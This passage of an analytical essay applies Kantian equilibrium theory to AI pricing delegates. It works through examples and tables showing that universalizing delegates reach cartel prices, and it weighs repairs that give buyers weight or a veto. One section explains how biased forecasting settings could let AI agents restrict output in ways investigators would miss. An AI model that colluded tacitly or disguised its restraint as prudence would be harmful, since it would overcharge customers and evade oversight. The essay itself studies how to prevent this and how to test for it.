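Roemer's main result is that Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other set of choices would make one player better off without making another worse off. The theorem applies to strictly monotone games, in which a player who does more always harms the others, as in fishing, or always helps them, as in giving to a public cause.

When two identical players both choose 3 in the 12 − Q game, no pair of unequal choices would leave one better off and neither worse off. If such a pair existed, the player with the smaller choice would earn even more if the other reduced theirs to match, since each player is harmed by the other's effort. Both players would then be making the same choice and earning more than they do at 3. This is impossible, because 3 is the shared choice that earns them the most.

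The theorem can fail in games that are not monotone. Roemer's example is a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

Efficiency here means efficiency for the players. Roemer distinguishes an outcome that is efficient "in the game" from one that is efficient in the whole economy. The game allows only outcomes in which each fisher keeps what they catch, while the economy includes every way of dividing the fish and the work. Roemer proves that Kantian fishers reach an outcome that is efficient in both senses. If everyone works 10 per cent longer, each fisher's share of the catch stays the same, so a fisher who does a quarter of the work does a quarter of the extra work and receives a quarter of the extra fish. Each fisher therefore weighs the extra fish the lake would yield against the extra work needed to catch them, whereas a self-interested fisher also counts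 fish that the neighbours would otherwise have caught.

Even this wider economy contains only the fishers, who eat their own catch. The proof depends on their gains from extra work being the same as everybody's gains, which is true on the small lake with a fixed world price. Each extra boat-day there adds 12 − 2Q fish to the total catch, which falls to zero at Q = 6. In the market, 12 − 2Q is the extra revenue sellers get from one more unit, while the unit is worth its price, 12 − Q, to its buyer. At Q = 6 the sellers would gain nothing by producing slightly more, although a buyer would pay 6 for a product that costs nothing to make.

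Kantian sellers therefore produce only as much as a cartel would, at their customers' expense. The theorem still holds, because no other outcome would make one seller better off without making the other worse off.

Roemer's account of when people reason in this way has the same gap. It requires solidarity, meaning that people see they are "in the same boat", and trust that others will reason likewise. Two sellers in a price war are also in the same boat. Roemer's lecture slides, *How we cooperate*, include strikes among the examples of Kantian cooperation. Strikers withhold labour to raise its price at the employer's expense, and many people who condemn cartels approve of strikes. Roemer also recognizes that groups can cooperate internally to fight their neighbours. The theory explains how members of a group can act together, but they need some other reason to decide whether they should.

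Kantian cooperation also doesn't depend on punishment. Roemer thinks economists rely too much on punishment to explain cooperation, because punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off and people who expect a last round have no selfish reason to punish in that round. Kantian sellers would choose 3 even if they met only once, so they don't need a discount factor of 9/17 or more. Roemer does expect most people to be conditional Kantians, who use the rule only when they trust that enough others will, and he thinks this trust usually comes from experience. But two delegates built to use the rule could each work out the answer alone. They would charge the cartel price without a message, an agreement or a threat, and neither Harrington's definition of collusion nor the main American and European prohibitions would cover them.

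### Morality by degrees

In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a graded version, *homo moralis*, for people who are partly selfish and partly Kantian. A number κ (kappa), from 0 for purely selfish to 1 for purely Kantian, measures how much weight a person puts on the question "what if the others did as I do?" *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), which uses the idea to study shoppers, defines a person with morality κ as one who chooses as if each of the others would, with probability κ, switch to the same choice.

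Suppose a participant in the 12 − Q game chooses q and the other chooses s. With probability 1 − κ the other stays at s, and with probability κ it copies q. The participant therefore maximizes

(1 − κ) q(12 − q − s) + κ q(12 − 2q)

The best q is the one at which a small change makes no difference:

(1 − κ)(12 − 2q − s) + κ(12 − 4q) = 0

If both participants have the same κ, they make the same choice in equilibrium, so s = q. The condition then simplifies to 12 − (3 + κ)q = 0, which gives

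q = 12/(3 + κ)

If the two participants are sellers, more of this morality means less output and a higher price.

| κ | Output of each seller | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.69 | 4.62 | 34.1 | 27.3 |
| 0.50 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.20 | 5.60 | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 18.0 |

Buyers lose more than sellers gain at every step up in κ, and the last step is the most lopsided. When κ rises from 0.75 to 1, sellers gain less than 0.2 and buyers lose about 2.5.

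If the participants fish the small lake instead, the second column is their effort and the fourth is their catch. The catch rises with κ, and buyers are unaffected because the world price doesn't change. A developer who set κ at 1 in a general-purpose delegate would both help the lake and harm the market.

### Kantian firms with selfish rivals

A principal deciding whether to use a Kantian delegate would want to know what happens when competitors don't use one. *Kant-Nash Equilibria in a Quantity-Setting Oligopoly* (Long 2016) studies markets where some firms are Kantian and others maximize their own profit. Long calls the outcome an exclusive Kant-Nash equilibrium if each Kantian firm imagines that only the other Kantian firms would change their output along with it, and an inclusive one if it imagines that every firm would.

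Suppose three firms with no production costs sell in a market where the price is 12 − Q, with Q the total output. If all three are selfish, each produces 3 and earns 9, and the price is 3. If two are Kantian and each imagines only the other following its choice, they produce 2 each, the selfish firm produces 4, and the price rises to 4. The Kantian firms then earn 8 each, less than the 9 they would have earned by competing, while the selfish firm earns 16.

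If the two Kantian firms imagine all three firms changing output together, they want total output to be 6. But as long as the Kantian firms sell anything, the selfish firm produces enough to take the total above 6. The Kantian firms keep cutting back until they leave the market, and the selfish firm supplies all 6 units at the monopoly price.

*Moral Geometry* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) finds the same result for one Kantian firm and one selfish firm. The Kantian firm sells nothing, and buyers pay as much as if both firms had been Kantian. A *homo moralis* seller with κ = 1 produces 3 whatever its rival does, so it would stay in the market. The rival would produce 4.5, and the price would be 4.5. The two formulas give the same result when every seller follows them, but they lead to quite different prices when only one seller does.

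Firms that compete on price don't face the same risk of being driven out. In one example from Sloev and Lianos, each shop's sales equal 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Two selfish shops each charge about 6.67 and earn 44.4. If one shop is Kantian, it charges 8.57 and earns 42.9, while its rival's best response is to charge 7.14, which earns 51. One Kantian delegate is therefore enough to raise prices at both shops, but its own shop earns less and the rival earns more, so a profit-seeking principal would prefer that the rival had the Kantian delegate instead.

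Researchers in this field call the selfish player's advantage free-riding and look for ways to remove it. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, propose one for a public goods game. The Kantian player multiplies only the part of each contribution that exceeds what a selfish person would give. A selfish player has no excess to multiply, so the Kantian player can't imagine the selfish one giving more, and gives the selfish amount too. Two Kantian players can still reach the efficient contribution.

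The same device works for a cartel. Suppose a seller in the 12 − Q market applies the rule to its restraint, measured as how far its output falls below 4. Two such sellers can both stay at 4, where there is no restraint to multiply, or both cut to 3. If only one seller follows the rule, it stays at 4 and competes. Because the seller cooperates only with other Kantians, a principal has much less reason to fear installing the rule. This makes the rule more useful for contributors to a public good, but also more dangerous for a seller's customers.

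### Research spending

Kantian pricing can differ from cartel pricing when firms also invest in research. *A Kantian Analysis of Pricing and R & D* (Donduran and Ünveren, 2021) models two firms that first pay for research, which gives each a chance of finding a cheaper way to make the product. The firms then see which technology each has and set prices. The paper compares competition, Kantian cooperation and a cartel, and varies how much of one firm's research benefits the other.

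Kantian pricing leads to at least as much research as cartel pricing when none of the research spills over to the rival, and to no more than cartel pricing when all of it does. Most of the arrangements in the paper produce less research than would be best for society. The exception is Kantian pricing combined with competition in research, which can produce too much.

In the paper's model without spillovers, a firm that alone finds the cheaper technology takes the whole monopoly profit. If both firms find it, each earns half, although the second discovery adds nothing for society. If the firms competed on price, the second discovery would earn nothing, because two equally efficient rivals would push the price down to cost. The chance to take half the market can therefore make Kantian firms spend too much on looking for the technology.

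A Kantian seller might use this result as a defence, because in the model competition leads to too little research. The defence is limited because research beyond the best level is wasteful, and the paper calculates that level as if customers could buy the product at cost. Customers of firms that cooperate on prices would get only part of the benefit of a cheaper technology.

### Choosing a delegate by the Kantian rule

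A principal could also apply the Kantian rule once, when choosing its delegate, and leave the delegate to compete normally. In Lee, Wang and Wu's *Hiring Biased Managers* (2025), the owners of two firms each hire a manager who may overestimate or underestimate the size of the market. The paper finds that self-interested owners pick relatively aggressive managers and Kantian owners pick relatively conservative ones, whether the firms compete on quantity or price.

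The quantity case is easy to work through in the 12 − Q market. Let a manager with bias b believe that the price will be 12 + b − Q, and suppose each manager knows the other's bias. If the biases are b₁ and b₂, the first manager produces (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3, and the true price is (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3. The first owner's profit is the product of the two:

(12 + 2b₁ − b₂)(12 − b₁ − b₂)/9

A self-interested owner takes the other manager's bias, b₂, as given. A manager who expects a bigger market produces more, which leads the other manager to produce less, so each owner wants a somewhat overconfident manager. The best b₁ satisfies 12 − 4b₁ − b₂ = 0, and with equal biases both owners choose 2.4. A Kantian owner chooses the bias it would like both managers to have, which is the b that maximizes (12 + b)(12 − 2b)/9, or −3.

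| Who decides output | Manager's bias | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners themselves, both selfish | None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Managers hired by selfish owners | +2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 |
| Managers hired by Kantian owners | −3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The profits in the last two rows match Lee and colleagues' formulas for identical products. Selfish owners who delegate enter a contest of overconfidence that costs them money and benefits their customers. Kantian owners avoid this contest and reach the cartel's output.

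If we replace the managers with AI agents, the bias could be a setting in the demand-forecasting software. Anyone who examined only the agents would find each one maximizing its own firm's expected profit and responding sensibly to its rival. Neither would be holding back for the other's sake or threatening to punish it. The forecasts would be too low, but cautious forecasts are common and can look prudent. The restraint comes from the principals' choice of agent, so an investigator would have to ask why both firms preferred software that underestimated the market by a quarter.

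The model assumes that each agent knows its rival's bias. Without that knowledge, hiring an overconfident agent could not make the rival cut back, so a selfish owner would have less reason to hire one.

### Would a real Kantian join the cartel?

A reader of Kant might object that these sellers are Kantian only in name. In a 2020 symposium on Roemer's book, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees pointed out that Roemer's theory picks an action, while Kant's imperative tests a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. A maxim normally includes the person's purpose, and the action "produce 3" doesn't. "Limit our catch so that the fish can recover" and "limit our output so that customers have to pay us more" are maxims that both lead to q = 3, but someone could accept the first and reject the second.

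The cartel's maxim has bad results when everyone follows it. If the sellers in every market restricted output to raise prices, each seller would pay cartel prices for everything it bought. Each cartel would cost its customers more than its members gained, so people who owned and bought an average share of everything would lose. An owner who earned a great deal from one cartel and bought little might still be happy for everyone to follow the maxim. Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means might rule out the maxim even then, but applying the principle would require a separate argument about what sellers owe their customers.

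Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, accepts the distinction between actions and maxims and admits to having been ambiguous about whether Kantian reasoning is rational or moral. This ambiguity matters for the cartel. If the rule is a way for self-interested players to do better together, the sellers have used it successfully and have no reason to consider buyers. If it is a moral rule, its defenders need to explain why buyers don't count. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) calls the link to Kant's ideas "quite loose" and suggests another interpretation, rule utilitarianism, which holds that people should follow the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. But utilitarians count everyone's welfare, so this interpretation fits Roemer's formula only when nobody outside the game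 is affected.

In the same symposium, Itai Sher raised the separate problem of what it means for everyone to do "the same". Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, illustrate it with two countries that both benefit from lower emissions, where one can cut them at lower cost. If each country asks whether everybody should increase their emission cuts by the same percentage, the country with lower costs gets a payoff of 2.19 and the other gets 1.83. If each asks whether everybody should increase their spending on cuts by the same percentage, both get 2.03. Both countries do better under either version than by acting separately, but the country with lower costs would prefer the question about cuts, and the other would prefer the question about spending.

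Sher concluded that the theory needs a moral reason for measuring actions one way rather than another. According to Sloev and Lianos, Roemer agrees that the answer depends on the measure, but regards the choice of measure as part of the theory's moral content. That position is reasonable if the people choosing the measure are impartial. In *Moral Geometry*, a Kantian firm may choose its own scale and announce it before both firms set their prices at the same time. The Kantian firm can then earn more than it would if both firms were selfish, because its rival can work out from the scale that it will charge more, and so charges more too.

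The two identical sellers settle on an output of 3 whatever scale they use, as long as they both use the same one. The problem in their case is who "everyone" includes. Roemer's reply to Sher suggests a possible solution, because a theory that needs a moral judgement about what counts as the same action can also include one about whose payoffs count.

Testing maxims would add information that the formula lacks, because a maxim includes the purpose of an action, and the fishery and the cartel have the same payoffs but different purposes. But people can state their purposes selectively. The sellers might say their maxim was to keep prices steady so that small firms could survive. Gold warns that if players may describe their actions in any way that makes them symmetrical, almost any behaviour can count as Kantian, and maxims are at least as flexible.

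A delegate that learns from its own profits has no purpose beyond raising them. To apply Kant's test to it, someone would have to tell it who else its choices affect and how. They would also have to reword the question "what if everyone did the same?", because buyers have no output to cut by a quarter.

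## Adding outsiders to the universalization rule

Buyers produce nothing, but a version of Roemer's question still applies to them. In the 12 − Q market they buy whatever the sellers make, so if every seller cut output by a quarter, purchases would fall by a quarter too. We can therefore ask whether any seller or buyer would prefer to multiply all these quantities by the same factor. Sellers are content only when the total is 6. Buyers want more at a lower price, so they object to 6 and to every larger total until the product is free. No output satisfies both sides, so the market has no Kantian equilibrium once buyers belong to the group. On the small lake, fish sell at a fixed world price, so buyers don't mind how much these firms catch, and 6 boat-days is still a Kantian equilibrium.

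A rule that includes outsiders, such as buyers, needs a way to settle conflicts between them and the participants. It can assign a weight to outsiders' gains, give outsiders a veto, or have participants imagine changing places with them.

### Weighting outsiders' gains

Suppose each seller still imagines both sellers producing the same amount, but adds to its own profit λ (lambda) times half of consumer surplus, its share as one of two sellers. Both sellers then want the total output that maximizes

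Q(12 − Q) + λQ²/2

A small increase in Q changes this sum by 12 − 2Q + λQ, which is zero at

Q = 12/(2 − λ)

When the rule gives consumer surplus no weight (λ = 0), the sellers produce 6, the cartel output. At λ = ½ they produce 8, as they would under competition. At λ = 1 they produce 12, and the price falls to cost, which is zero here. On the small lake, the firms choose 6 boat-days at every λ, because consumer surplus is the same however much they fish. Including the effect on buyers therefore means the rule now distinguishes the market from the lake.

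If λ is too low, buyers are worse off than under ordinary competition. When n sellers compete independently, they produce 12n/(n + 1) in total. The weighted rule produces more than that only if

λ > 1 − 1/n

To charge less than selfish sellers would, two sellers following the rule must give customers' gains a weight above ½, and ten must give them a weight above 0.9. Ten delegates that followed the rule and valued a customer's gain at 80 per cent of their own principal's would charge 2, whereas ten selfish delegates would charge about 1.09.

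Raising λ to 1 solves this problem but leaves the sellers with no profit. If each also had a fixed cost of 5, for rent or machinery, both would lose money unless λ were about 0.92 or less. Few principals would choose a delegate that was bound to lose them money. A programmer could also set the weight too high by accident. If each of two delegates weighed its own firm's profit against the whole of consumer surplus instead of half of it, a weight of ½ would have the same effect as λ = 1.

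The bidding ring is harder to deal with. With the ring, the bidders gain 80 and the seller receives 20, so the outcome's value under the rule is 80 + 20λ. Without it, the bidders gain 20 and the seller receives 80, so the value is 20 + 80λ. The rule therefore favours the ring at every weight below 1 and ranks the two outcomes equally at exactly 1. A weight above 1 would forbid the ring, but in the 12 − Q market it would make sellers produce more than 12 and pay customers to take the product away. No single weight both forbids the ring and lets the sellers avoid a loss.

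On the regional lake, where the catch affects the price, a weight of ½ leads fishers to an effort of about 0.25, and a weight of 1 leads them to the efficient 0.35. A weight of ⅙ is enough to leave buyers as well off as under unrestrained use. The weight needed to protect buyers varies by case, so a developer who tested a delegate on the lake might set it far too low for the market.

Economists have studied firms that value their customers' gains, usually as a model of corporate social responsibility. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms Ability to Collude*, found that two colluding firms behave more competitively when they put weight on consumer surplus. Cunha and Mota (2020), in *Coordinated Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, confirmed that this weight also makes collusion harder to sustain.

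Collusion can sometimes benefit firms without hurting buyers if one of the firms cares about buyers. Mota (2020), in *Essays on Collusion*, models a private firm and a state-owned one. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and producing q units costs a firm q²/2, so production is cheapest when the two share it equally. Suppose the state firm values consumer surplus as much as its own profit. If the firms compete, the state firm produces 1/2 and the private firm produces 1/6. If they collude, each produces 1/3. Total output and the price stay the same, but each firm's profit rises by a third because total production costs fall.

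| State firm's weight on consumer surplus (the rest is on profit) | Total output if they compete | Total output if they collude | Effect of collusion on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Lose |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Gain |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Lose |

Buyers lose in the last row because the state firm, acting alone, would have sold at a loss to keep prices down, and collusion allows it to stop. This collusion is also less stable than an ordinary cartel. Two firms that care only about profit can sustain collusion with a discount factor of about 0.52, but they need 0.67 when the state firm gives buyers equal weight, because it is then tempted to sell more than agreed. In another of Mota's models, where both firms buy an essential input from a monopolist, collusion never benefits buyers or the supplier, who is also an outsider and has no weight in either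 firm's decisions.

### Giving outsiders a veto

Vetoing options that harm outsiders avoids having to choose how much weight to give their interests. Each participant may hold back only if everyone holding back in the same way would leave outsiders no worse off than under the benchmark. Among the options that pass this test, the participant picks the one it would most like everyone to adopt.

In the two-seller market, consumer surplus must be at least 32, so total output must be at least 8 and the sellers have to compete. The ring fails because the seller of the item must receive at least 80. The firms on the small lake may cut back to 6 boat-days. If unrestrained use is the benchmark, fishers on the regional lake may cut effort to 0.2 and keep the whole gain, as under the no-harm test.

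The veto differs from an ordinary no-harm test because it considers what happens if every seller makes the same cut. Suppose a hundred sellers share the 12 − Q market and one of them cuts output by a tenth. Consumer surplus falls from 70.6 to 70.4, a loss an investigator could easily dismiss as trivial. If all hundred do the same, it falls to 57.2. Under the veto, each seller must consider the second figure, so it cannot excuse its own cut as small.

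Universalizing can also make a rule too strict. If every bakery in a town closed on Mondays, people would have no fresh bread that day, so the veto would forbid even one bakery from closing on Mondays. The baker's principle is better described as "close on a day when others are open", which every bakery could follow without hurting customers. But a cartel member could similarly describe its principle as "cut output when others are producing plenty", so someone other than the participants has to check the description.

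The choice of benchmark is a problem for the no-harm test, and it matters at least as much here. If the benchmark on the regional lake is two licensed firms acting alone at an effort of 0.30, the veto keeps them at 0.30, so universalization doesn't change what they do.

Participants can also need protection from one another. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, describes two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who can contribute to something they both use. Each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the money they have left. Acting separately, the richer person contributes 1.5 and the poorer nothing, for payoffs of 2.25 and 1.5. Under Roemer's multiplicative rule, each gives half their income. This is efficient, but it leaves the poorer person with a payoff of 1, worse off than when they acted separately.

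Grillo instead counts people's choices as alike if everyone gains the same amount compared with the Nash equilibrium. The richer person then contributes about 1.81 and the poorer about 0.19, and each gains 0.125.

We can extend this idea to outsiders by treating buyers as one of the parties who must gain equally. In the two-seller market, no change in output from 8 helps both sides, so the sellers stay there. On the regional lake, if fishers and buyers each count as one party, effort settles near 0.37 and each side gains about 0.073. This fixes the main fault of the veto, which let the fishers keep the whole gain. But the result depends on how we count the parties. If two fishing companies and the buyers count as three, buyers get only a third of the gain and effort falls to about 0.30. Grillo points out that equal gains make sense only if we can compare what a gain is worth to different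 people.

A simpler remedy is to combine a weight with the veto. The delegate competes normally and considers outsiders only when deciding whether to hold back. It may hold back only if general restraint would raise the sum of everyone's gains, counting outsiders equally, and leave the outsiders no worse off. Among the options that pass, it picks the one with the largest sum. The sellers then produce 8 and keep their ordinary profits instead of selling at cost. The table compares this combination with the other rules, with unrestrained use as the benchmark on the regional lake.

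| Universalization rule | Output in two-seller market | Boat-days on small lake | Effort on regional lake | Bidding ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only participants count | 6 | 6 | 0.18 | Allowed |
| Weight of ½ on outsiders | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | Allowed |
| Weight of 1 on outsiders | 12 | 6 | 0.35 | Indifferent |
| Veto for outsiders | 8 | 6 | 0.20 | Forbidden |
| Weight of 1, for restraint only, plus veto | 8 | 6 | 0.35 | Forbidden |

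The combination gives the best results in these cases, but it needs the most information. The delegate has to know the benchmark and how much outsiders gain or lose at every level of restraint.

### Imagining every market as a cartel

Sellers are also buyers, so they too would pay more if every market became a cartel. Asking sellers to imagine this is a way to include outsiders in the rule without making sellers care about them.

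Esposito and Pessina call the underlying conflict the "Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma", in which everyone would like to be a monopolist while everyone else competes. In their example, Robinson controls the water on an island and Friday controls the coconuts. Each collects 10 units and can either bring them all to trade or hide 8 to make the good seem scarce. Each person's payoff is the square root of the product of his water and coconuts.

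| | Friday trades openly | Friday hides 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson trades openly | 5.0 each | Robinson 2.2, Friday 6.7 |
| Robinson hides 8 | Robinson 6.7, Friday 2.2 | 3.0 each |

Each islander gains by hiding goods, whatever the other does, but both would rather live on an island where nobody hides anything. Esposito and Pessina conclude that self-interested people would adopt a rule requiring every producer to serve its customers. They compare this rule to the Golden Rule, but don't expect people to follow it without enforcement. A third islander, Robina, therefore inspects one of the two at random and keeps whatever she finds hidden. This threat is only just strong enough, because a 50% chance of losing the hidden goods makes hiding exactly as profitable as trading openly.

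The example supports competition, but it doesn't settle whether to measure consumer surplus or total surplus because, as Esposito and Pessina acknowledge, both measures rank open trade by both islanders first. They prefer the consumer standard partly because it can be stated as a duty each producer owes its customers, which everyone has reason to accept.

We can apply the same reasoning to the 12 − Q market. Suppose an economy consists of many such markets, each with two sellers, and everyone is a seller in exactly one of them. If every market becomes a cartel, each seller's profit rises from 16 to 18. Buyers lose 14 in each market, or 7 per person in the economy. Someone who buys an average amount therefore gains 2 as a seller and loses 7 as a buyer.

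People who buy less than average lose less. Someone who buys x times the average share loses 7x, which is smaller than the gain of 2 when x is below 2/7. An owner who saves most of their income, or who lives abroad and shops there, might fall below that level.

This person would want each market's output to maximize

Q(12 − Q)/2 + xQ²/4

The first term is a seller's half of the profit in its own market. The second is what the seller gains as a buyer across all markets. The best output is 12/(2 − x), which is the formula for the weighted rule with x in place of λ. Imagining every market as a cartel has the same effect as giving buyers a weight, but the weight depends on how much the seller buys. A seller who buys an average amount has a weight of 1 and wants prices equal to cost in every market. The weight falls to 0 for a seller who buys nothing, and that seller wants cartels everywhere.

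The argument persuades fewer people when markets are more competitive to begin with. With ten sellers in each market, anyone who buys less than about 58 per cent of the average would prefer universal cartels. With very many sellers, the figure approaches two thirds. Competition leaves these sellers almost no profit, so each gains more from a cartel relative to what buyers lose.

The calculation also assumes that everyone sells something. A pensioner with no shares would lose from universal cartels and gain nothing, but when two firms set their prices, their owners ask only whether they themselves would lose. Many delegates act for companies, which buy supplies but not groceries, so a company's own purchases are a poor guide to what its owners or customers would lose.

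Bidding rings are a problem for this approach too. If rings formed at every auction, someone who took each role equally often would break even, losing 60 as the seller and gaining a total of 60 in the two bidder roles. People who usually buy at auctions would favour the rings and people who usually sell would oppose them, so the answer would depend on who was asked.

### Not knowing which side one is on

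We can remove the advantage of people who buy little by asking participants to choose without knowing who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people judge social arrangements as if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. Grillo notes that Alger and Weibull similarly give each player the same chance of every role when they extend *homo moralis*, their partly selfish and partly Kantian player, to games in which the players differ.

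If we include buyers among the roles, someone with an equal chance of being each person would want the largest possible total surplus. This is the weighted rule with λ = 1, so the results are again an output of 12, no profit, and indifference to the bidding ring. The equal chance of being each person explains why everyone should have the same weight.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", but argued that they would give priority to whoever ended up worst off. He meant this rule for a society's basic institutions, and it is awkward to apply to a single market. Suppose the 12 − Q market has two sellers and two equal buyers, and we count only what each gains there. The worst-off person then does best at an output of 8, where all four gain 16. With a hundred equal buyers, that output rises to about 11.9, because each buyer gains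 less than each seller until the price is close to zero. The answer would also change if we counted people's total wealth, since a customer might be richer than either seller.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He decides what is reasonable by comparing the objections of individuals, without adding up many small ones to outweigh a large one.

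This handles the bidding ring better than equal weights do. If the two bidders split their gain, each is 30 better off and the seller is 60 worse off, so the seller has the strongest objection. It also explains why someone who buys fish for two years and then moves away shouldn't be able to block a plan to rebuild the regional lake. That person loses a little, but people who will depend on the lake for decades could object more strongly to leaving it close to ruin.

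Cartels with many customers are harder to rule out if we compare only individual losses. Suppose the two-seller market has a thousand equal buyers. The cartel costs each buyer 0.014 and gives each seller 2, so each seller has a far stronger objection to a ban than any buyer has to the cartel.

Scanlon's defenders can reply that people accept or reject principles for general use, and that a principle allowing one cartel allows all of them. If cartels were everywhere, a person who buys an average amount would lose 7, more than the 2 any seller would lose from a ban. A poor person who buys less might lose under 2 in money but suffer more from the loss than a seller would, and Scanlon's approach can take that into account. Universalization is useful here because it combines losses too small for anyone to complain about into one that a person would notice.

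### How much universalization contributes

The repairs combine universalization with concern for outsiders, and we can test each part separately. In the table, a delegate that doesn't universalize takes the other participant's choice as given. When delegates are concerned for buyers, each gives them a weight of 1 and counts half of consumer surplus.

| What the delegate counts | Does it universalize? | Boat-days on small lake | Output in two-seller market |
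|---|---|---|---|
| Own principal only | No | 8 | 8 |
| Own principal only | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Own principal and buyers | No | 8 | 12 |
| Own principal and buyers | Yes | 6 | 12 |
| Everyone equally, including the other participant | No | 6 | 12 |

Universalization accounts for the whole improvement on the lake, while concern for buyers accounts for the whole improvement in the market. When the weight on buyers' interests (λ) is below 1, universalization reduces the benefit to buyers. At λ = ½, delegates that universalize produce 8, while delegates that simply respond to each other produce 9.6.

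The results in the last row match those in the row above, even though the last row doesn't use universalization. A delegate that cares equally about everyone already counts the fish its neighbour would lose, so it doesn't need to imagine both of them fishing more. Universalization can therefore substitute for concern about the other participants, but not for concern about outsiders.

Universalization is still a useful substitute. When the participants are alike, a delegate can work out what general restraint would do for its own principal without knowing its rivals' profits, which they may have good reason to keep secret. Universalization also helps when restraint works only if everyone joins in. Suppose young fish survive in a spawning ground only if both firms keep out. A delegate that cares about everyone but expects the other firm to fish there would achieve nothing by staying away, so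 it fishes too. If both expect this, they destroy the spawning ground, even though each correctly judged the effect of its own choice. Delegates that universalize compare only two outcomes, both firms fishing there and both keeping out, and choose the better one.

An experiment with people gives some further evidence that concern for others matters more than the ability to act together. *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility* (2024) describes a laboratory market in which pairs of firms could coordinate on whether to sell a fairer product. Only pairs with little concern for others did so. They increased trade in the fair product, but there were signs that consumers lost on balance. Across all pairs, coordination had no significant effect on trade in the fair product. This evidence is indirect because the experiment let firms coordinate but did not prompt them to universalize.

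### Who counts as everyone

The results also depend on how we measure each player's action. Roemer's multiplicative rule normally measures actions from zero. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that if we can choose a different starting point for each player, we can make any efficient outcome a Kantian equilibrium, provided that every player is doing something in it.

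In Grillo's example, the ordinary Kantian outcome left the poorer person worse off than before. If we instead assume the richer person would give the first 1.54 of their contribution anyway, and apply the rule only to what each person gives beyond that, the outcome in which both gain 0.125 becomes Kantian. This is because neither person would want to multiply the remaining contributions, about 0.19 from the poorer and 0.27 from the richer, by a common factor. With another starting point, a different division would satisfy the same rule.

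Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because people can choose a fair outcome and then use Kantian reasoning to reach it. But in *Moral Geometry*, they find that the same freedom can serve one side. A Kantian player who may rescale each player's actions separately can make its moral condition match that of a self-interested leader, who moves first and profits from the other player's predictable response.

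Changing the starting point doesn't help buyers. It can change how the two sellers in the 12 − Q market divide production, but their total output is the cartel's 6 in every division that is efficient for them.

The cartel can still count as efficient when we consider buyers as well as sellers. If the sellers can change only their output, any increase from the cartel's level of 6 helps buyers but lowers the sellers' joint profit. Every output from 6 to 12 is efficient in this sense, because none is better for both sides than another. We still need a weight, a veto or some other view of fairness to choose among them.

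Roemer's rule uses one list of people to determine both whose actions change in the imagined case and whose gains count. The repairs still change only the participants' actions, but they also count outsiders' gains. This answers the objection that consumers don't set prices, since a person can have a stake in the participants' actions without taking part in them.

Adding only some of the outsiders can make matters worse. Suppose each unit sold in the 12 − Q market causes pollution that costs the neighbours 3. The best output is 9 if sellers, buyers and neighbours count equally. If two competing sellers each take full account of the neighbours but ignore buyers, they produce 3 each, and their total of 6 matches the cartel's output without any coordination. If they also universalize, the total falls to 4.5.

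*Corporate Environmentalism in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Yanase, 2013) found a similar effect in a model where pollution builds up over time. When firms became more concerned about the environment, consumer surplus and social welfare fell in the short run, while profits could rise if the firms had cared little before. In the example, the sellers' concern for their neighbours cuts output from 8 to 6 and raises their joint profit from 32 to 36. Consumer surplus falls by 14, but the neighbours' losses fall by only 6. A delegate that reported this concern would be telling the truth, and its principal would have good reason to encourage the concern because it raises profit.

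The list can also be too long, since rivals with a veto could block ordinary competition. The veto has to apply only to decisions to hold back, and only parties outside the restraint should have it. A firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival has no claim under this rule, but a firm that a cartel shuts out of the market does.

Sloev and Lianos suggest that people could agree on starting points through a social contract, since minimum standards are often easier to agree on than a final division. They don't say how people would reach that agreement. If only the sellers take part, they can agree on terms that are fair to one another and still overcharge buyers. Buyers or their representatives therefore need a say in the starting points before the delegates apply the universalization rule.

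## Testing whether delegates are colluding

Whoever chooses a delegate's rule still has to find out how the delegate behaves with other delegates. The usual way is to put copies of the delegates in a simulated market, where a tester can calculate both the competitive price and the monopoly price. If the delegates charge close to the monopoly price, the tester can force one of them to cut its price and see whether the others punish it. Reading the delegates' explanations also helps, as does repeating the test with more sellers or different AI models.

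These steps can show how delegates sustain restraint, but not whether it protects a lake or overcharges customers.

### Measuring prices against two benchmarks

Many of the experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In the version with two sellers, each unit costs 1 to supply. The products differ slightly, so a seller who undercuts the other wins some of its customers but not all. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells to this share of customers:

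w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + 1)

Here w₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)), and w₂ is the same expression with p₂. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

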